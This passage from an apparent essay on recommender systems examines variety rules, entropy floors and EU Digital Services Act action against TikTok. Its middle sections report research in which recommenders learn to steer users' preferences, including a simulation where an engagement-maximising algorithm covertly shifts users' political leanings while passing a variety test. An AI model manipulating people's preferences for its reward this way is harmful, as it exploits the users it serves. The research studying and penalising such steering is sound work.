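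This is weak evidence about how much variety people will tolerate, because the users never saw these lists. A hit means only that the recommender predicted a choice the user made without it. A more varied list covers more categories, so it will tend to miss more often if the user's past choices were narrow, even if that user would have enjoyed something new. Ayiku and colleagues also relied on differences in exploration that arose from the recommenders' ordinary behaviour, rather than varying exploration deliberately.

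The finding about short histories may be a statistical artefact. The method counts a user as saturated at the first increase in variety that doesn't raise their hit rate. Suppose variety has no effect and every list has a 5% chance of a hit. With four lists at each level of variety, about 85% of users would count as saturated at the first increase, mostly because they had no hits at either level. With 100 lists at each level, about 57% would. Users with short histories would therefore seem less tolerant of variety even if everyone responded the same way.

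### Why the results conflict

Studies differ in the kind of variety they examine, as well as in the period over which they measure use. Chen and colleagues measured diversity within a set of recommendations, while Agarwal and Brown's constraint applies to a user's whole history. Either can be varied while the other is narrow, so knowing the cost of one kind of variety may not help much in estimating the cost of the other.

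Spotify users who came to listen more widely mostly did so by relying less on algorithmic recommendations, so their loyalty is poor evidence of how users would respond if a platform imposed variety on them. Relevance mattered most to users with narrow tastes, and a diversity rule would change their recommendations the most. The rule's average effect could therefore hide a larger loss among these users.

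Even a trial in which engagement and diversity move in opposite directions doesn't show how much adding variety would reduce use. In the podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues, the personalised list increased streams and narrowed individual listening, but it also matched people's interests better than the popular list did. Adding variety to the personalised list might lose only part of the gain in streams.

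Some claims by platforms are not based on a trial. Instagram (2020) argued that showing people more of what they like eventually bores them. It illustrated how recommendations narrow with an urn that starts with one red and one grey marble and gains another marble of the colour drawn after each draw. Instagram wrote that one colour eventually dominates heavily, but in this model every long-run share of red is equally likely, so one colour exceeds 90% in only a fifth of cases.

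Platforms' own employees wrote or co-wrote much of the trial evidence too. A company has little reason to publish a test in which variety drove users away, and a company facing criticism over filter bubbles may be keen to publish a test in which variety helped. Outside researchers still depend on a platform's cooperation. In the sleep-reminder study, the platform didn't tell the researchers how large the boost was.

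## Does a variety rule protect people from being steered?

A variety rule might be worth having, even if people used the platform somewhat less, if it kept platforms from changing people's preferences for their own benefit. The algorithms described so far don't provide that protection by themselves, because a recommender can use the same methods to reach other targets. Agarwal and Brown's recommender can lead a user to a nearly even history, but it can also make one item dominate the user's choices if their liking grows with familiarity. Dean and Morgenstern's method for keeping preferences where they started can also move them to a target the platform picks. The reward in these models is the platform's, so an item that earns money counts as a success even if it leaves the user miserable.

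### When changing preferences is the aim

*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) models a platform whose objective is to change users' preferences. The platform has two items and two types of user, and aims to make as many users as possible type 1, who prefer item 1. An urn of coloured balls represents the population. Each visitor's type is drawn at random from the urn, and the platform knows the type before it chooses an item. The model then adds a ball of that item's colour to the urn if the visitor likes the item, and a ball of the other colour if not.

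Let b_ij be the probability that a type i user likes item j. Showing item 1 to a type 1 visitor adds a type 1 ball with probability b_11. Showing item 2 adds one with probability 1 − b_12, because a bad experience with item 2 counts in favor of item 1. The platform should therefore show this visitor item 1 if b_11 + b_12 is above 1, and item 2 otherwise. For type 2 visitors, the same test applies with b_21 + b_22.

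In one of the paper's simulations, type 1 users like item 1 with probability 0.7 and item 2 with probability 0.1, while type 2 users like them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 0.8 for each type, so the best rule promotes item 1 by showing everyone only item 2. Type 1 users, who prefer item 1, eventually make up 83% of the population, compared with 62.5% if everyone saw their favourite item and 50% if everyone saw item 1.

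A platform that depends on clicks would do badly with this policy, because in the long run only 17% of visitors like what they see, compared with 62.5% when everyone sees their favourite. The policy would suit an owner with some other motive, such as a political one. Nadkarni and colleagues also point out that people may come to dislike a platform that shows them things they dislike, so a platform with a rival could lose even more by steering this way. The population is also unrealistically easy to steer, since every visit increases support for one item or the other and none leaves preferences unchanged.

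When the platform doesn't know the probabilities in advance, a form of Thompson sampling learns them with regret that grows only as log T. Regret here counts missed chances to change the population, so low regret means the platform steers people efficiently.

### How much a variety rule limits steering

In the example, the long-run share of type 1 users is 5/6 − a/3, where a is the share of recommendations that go to item 1. Without any rule, the platform can move this share anywhere between 50% and 83%. If each item must get at least 30% of recommendations, the range narrows to 60–73%. If the split must stay even throughout, the share always settles at 67%.

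The variety has to hold throughout, not just in the overall totals. In a second version of the model, Nadkarni and colleagues keep the number of balls constant, so the effect of old recommendations wears off. With 100 balls and 10,000 visitors, the platform could show item 1 to the first 5,000 and item 2 to the rest. It would have shown both items equally often, yet the population would end up at about 83%.

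Agarwal and Brown's model allows a more general guarantee, because preferences there depend only on the memory vector. Suppose all past choices count equally and the entropy of the history is g below its maximum. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the items' shares and an even split add up to at most √(2g). If preferences are smooth with L = 1, each score stays within √(2g) of its value after an even history.

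With g = 0.02, an item that would score 0.5 after an even history scores between 0.3 and 0.7. This is a strict rule, which with ten categories limits each one to about 16.5% of choices. With g = 2, the level used in earlier examples, the bound on the shift in score is 2, which rules out nothing because scores only run from 0 to 1. In this model, therefore, only a strict variety rule guarantees protection.

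### Steering that passes a variety test

A recommender may also learn to steer people without anyone intending it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied algorithms that plan for long-term engagement. They say an algorithm exploits "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

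In their simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance for each of the others. Every right-wing recommendation makes this user more likely to click on left-wing items, up to a limit of 75%. The algorithm learned to test the user's tastes in roughly the first quarter of the session, show mostly right-wing items in the second quarter, and then switch to left-wing items. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' preferences didn't respond to its recommendations, and it gave them what they liked.

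The sequence is quite varied. If it has 18 left-wing, 4 centrist and 8 right-wing items, its entropy is 0.93, or 84% of the maximum for three sources. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the algorithm with a crude recommender that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then repeats the one with the best results. For the same user, the crude recommender would show about 23 left-wing items and three or four each of centrist and right-wing items, with an entropy of 0.68. An entropy floor of 0.9 would therefore rule out the crude recommender but allow the manipulative algorithm.

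Although the two policies earned similar rewards, the algorithm learned the manipulative one each time the researchers retrained it. But they built the polarising effect into the simulation, and attitudes barely moved in the video experiments by Liu and colleagues. The simulation is therefore evidence about what an algorithm could learn if such an effect existed, but much weaker evidence that platforms polarise people this way. The definition of tampering also covers influence that people would welcome, such as a recommender introducing someone to jazz because they will come to love it.

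### Measuring a shift requires a baseline

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to predict, before a platform deploys a recommender, how it would change people's preferences. They train a neural network on records of past menus and choices to estimate a user's current preferences, then use an assumed choice rule to predict the user's next choice. To test a new recommender, they draw a menu from it, simulate a choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

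They then compare the value of the simulated user's chosen items under the new preferences with their value under some baseline preferences. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. Suppose the chosen items are worth 0.9 to the user now, but would have been worth 0.3 under the first baseline and 0.6 under the second. The measured shift is 0.6 with the first baseline and 0.3 with the second.

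To discourage large shifts, Carroll and colleagues reward the recommender for actual engagement and for the items' value under both baselines. The table shows the results for simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
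| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term planner got the most engagement, but people ended up choosing things that were worthless by their original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced the planner's engagement by about 30%. These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform can observe. When the researchers scored the same recommenders with the trained network instead, the ranking of the two long-term planners stayed the same, but the network overestimated the unpenalised one's total across the three columns, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33. The researchers also designed the environment to reward manipulation, and real users may be harder to model.

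Neither baseline is neutral. If initial preferences are the baseline, a teenager's new interest in chemistry counts as a suspicious change, and Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender shouldn't try to keep people as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem, in which someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations suited to their earlier preferences.

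Carroll and colleagues call the preference changes that happen under a random recommender "natural", but these changes depend on the catalogue. If 70% of the videos are celebrity gossip, so are 70% of random recommendations, and the platform can alter what counts as natural by adding more gossip videos. Ideally, the researchers would measure how people's preferences would develop if they could see and take in everything on offer, but nobody can collect data on that.

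An entropy floor also has a baseline. The shortfall log n − H(p) equals the distance D(p ‖ q) from the user's choices p to an even split q, so the floor treats equal attention to every item as the ideal, though few people would choose that for themselves. Data can help estimate how far someone has moved from a baseline, but choosing the baseline means deciding which influences on a person are acceptable.

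### What an entropy floor misses

Suppose a catalogue has 100 videos, 20 of them about dieting. A user who watches only those 20, each equally often, has an entropy of 3.00. The rule with g = 2 requires at least 2.61, so it is satisfied even though every video the user watches is about dieting.

Measuring entropy over categories solves this problem, since a user who watches only one category has an entropy of zero. But the result depends on how the categories are drawn. Splitting the diet videos evenly into recipes, workouts and food diaries would raise this user's entropy from 0 to 1.10 without changing what they watch. Similarity measures, like those in the Spotify study by Anderson and colleagues, depend less on labels, though the platform still decides which features make two videos similar.

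A variety rule doesn't distinguish harmful categories from harmless ones either. If one of ten categories is videos about sadness and self-harm, a user could spend 30% of their choices on it, split the rest evenly, and still have 93% of the maximum entropy. For someone who watches 100 videos a day, that is 30 such videos daily. A minimum share for every category would require the platform to show some of these videos. A cap on that one category would work better, but it rests on a judgement about harm and has little to do with variety.

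Entropy also ignores order. If 30 of 300 videos are about sadness, the entropy is the same whether they are scattered through the feed or come one after another. Setting an entropy floor for each period helps. If every day meets the floor, so does any longer period made up of equally busy days. But short periods contain few choices. Ten random picks from ten categories have an average entropy of about 1.77, well below the maximum of 2.30, so a strict daily floor would often reject random choices as too narrow. It would also stop people from spending a Saturday on one series. Limiting how many videos on a few sensitive themes can appear in a row would interfere less.

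Users could set the targets themselves, as in the news search by Kapoor and colleagues, so that the standard comes from the person it affects. However, someone who has watched diet videos for months may ask for more of them, and holding that person to an earlier answer brings back the problem with the initial-preferences baseline. Also, the guarantee for Agarwal and Brown's 2022 algorithm holds only if the targets allow every distribution close to an even split. If a user wants no videos from some category, the recommender has to remove that category from the catalogue first.

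### Is it legitimate to impose variety?

One objection to a variety rule is that it is itself a paternalistic form of steering. A football fan who wants only football hasn't asked a platform to broaden their interests. In its learning stage, Agarwal and Brown's 2022 algorithm keeps showing people whatever they have chosen least. If preferences adapt to choices, this may change what the fan wants without their consent.

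The usual reply is that no recommender is neutral. Carroll and colleagues note that any way of choosing recommendations influences preferences to some extent. Without the rule, the fan's future tastes would depend partly on a ranking designed to maximise engagement, which the fan didn't choose either. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most.

Recommendations would still change people's preferences without the rule, as the reply says, but some kinds of influence are more acceptable than others. Offering an unfamiliar genre that people can ignore leaves them more freedom than showing them something they hate to provoke a reaction. A variety rule is easiest to defend if people can see it and switch it off. The case for a compulsory rule is stronger for children, and for content that does damage through repetition, because the people at risk may be the least able to notice what is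 happening.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no minimum level of variety. Article 27, as quoted in the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, along with any options for changing them. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender "which is not based on profiling".

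This option limits the use of personal data, but it doesn't guarantee variety. Showing everyone the same list of popular videos could qualify, and the statistical model of Netflix users discussed earlier predicts that such a list would make what people watch less diverse. People also have to find the option. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has filed a complaint alleging that YouTube makes its alternative hard to reach.

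The duties on systemic risk address steering more directly. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to systemic risks, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached both duties. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image.

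According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), European Commission officials deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They argued that such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. TikTok has a kind of variety rule, called dispersion, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission considers it ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It wants recommendations to follow what users explicitly ask for instead of how long they watch.

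TikTok can still contest the findings, but it could be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue if the final decision goes against it. Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok doesn't state in its risk report how much repetition dispersion allows. TikTok supports its risk rating with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules, but dispersion applies to videos that stay up. A better test would measure how often, and for how long, TikTok shows people potentially harmful videos in a row.

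TikTok may already have the data for such a test. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company kept a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repetition.

The Commission's scrutiny of recommendations extends beyond TikTok. In July 2026, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported a Commission finding that addictive features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations, violate the DSA. Some of the Commission's penalties this year concern other matters, such as the €550 million fine for AliExpress over unsafe and illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which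 would stop platforms from choosing what to show children based on engagement data alone. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.
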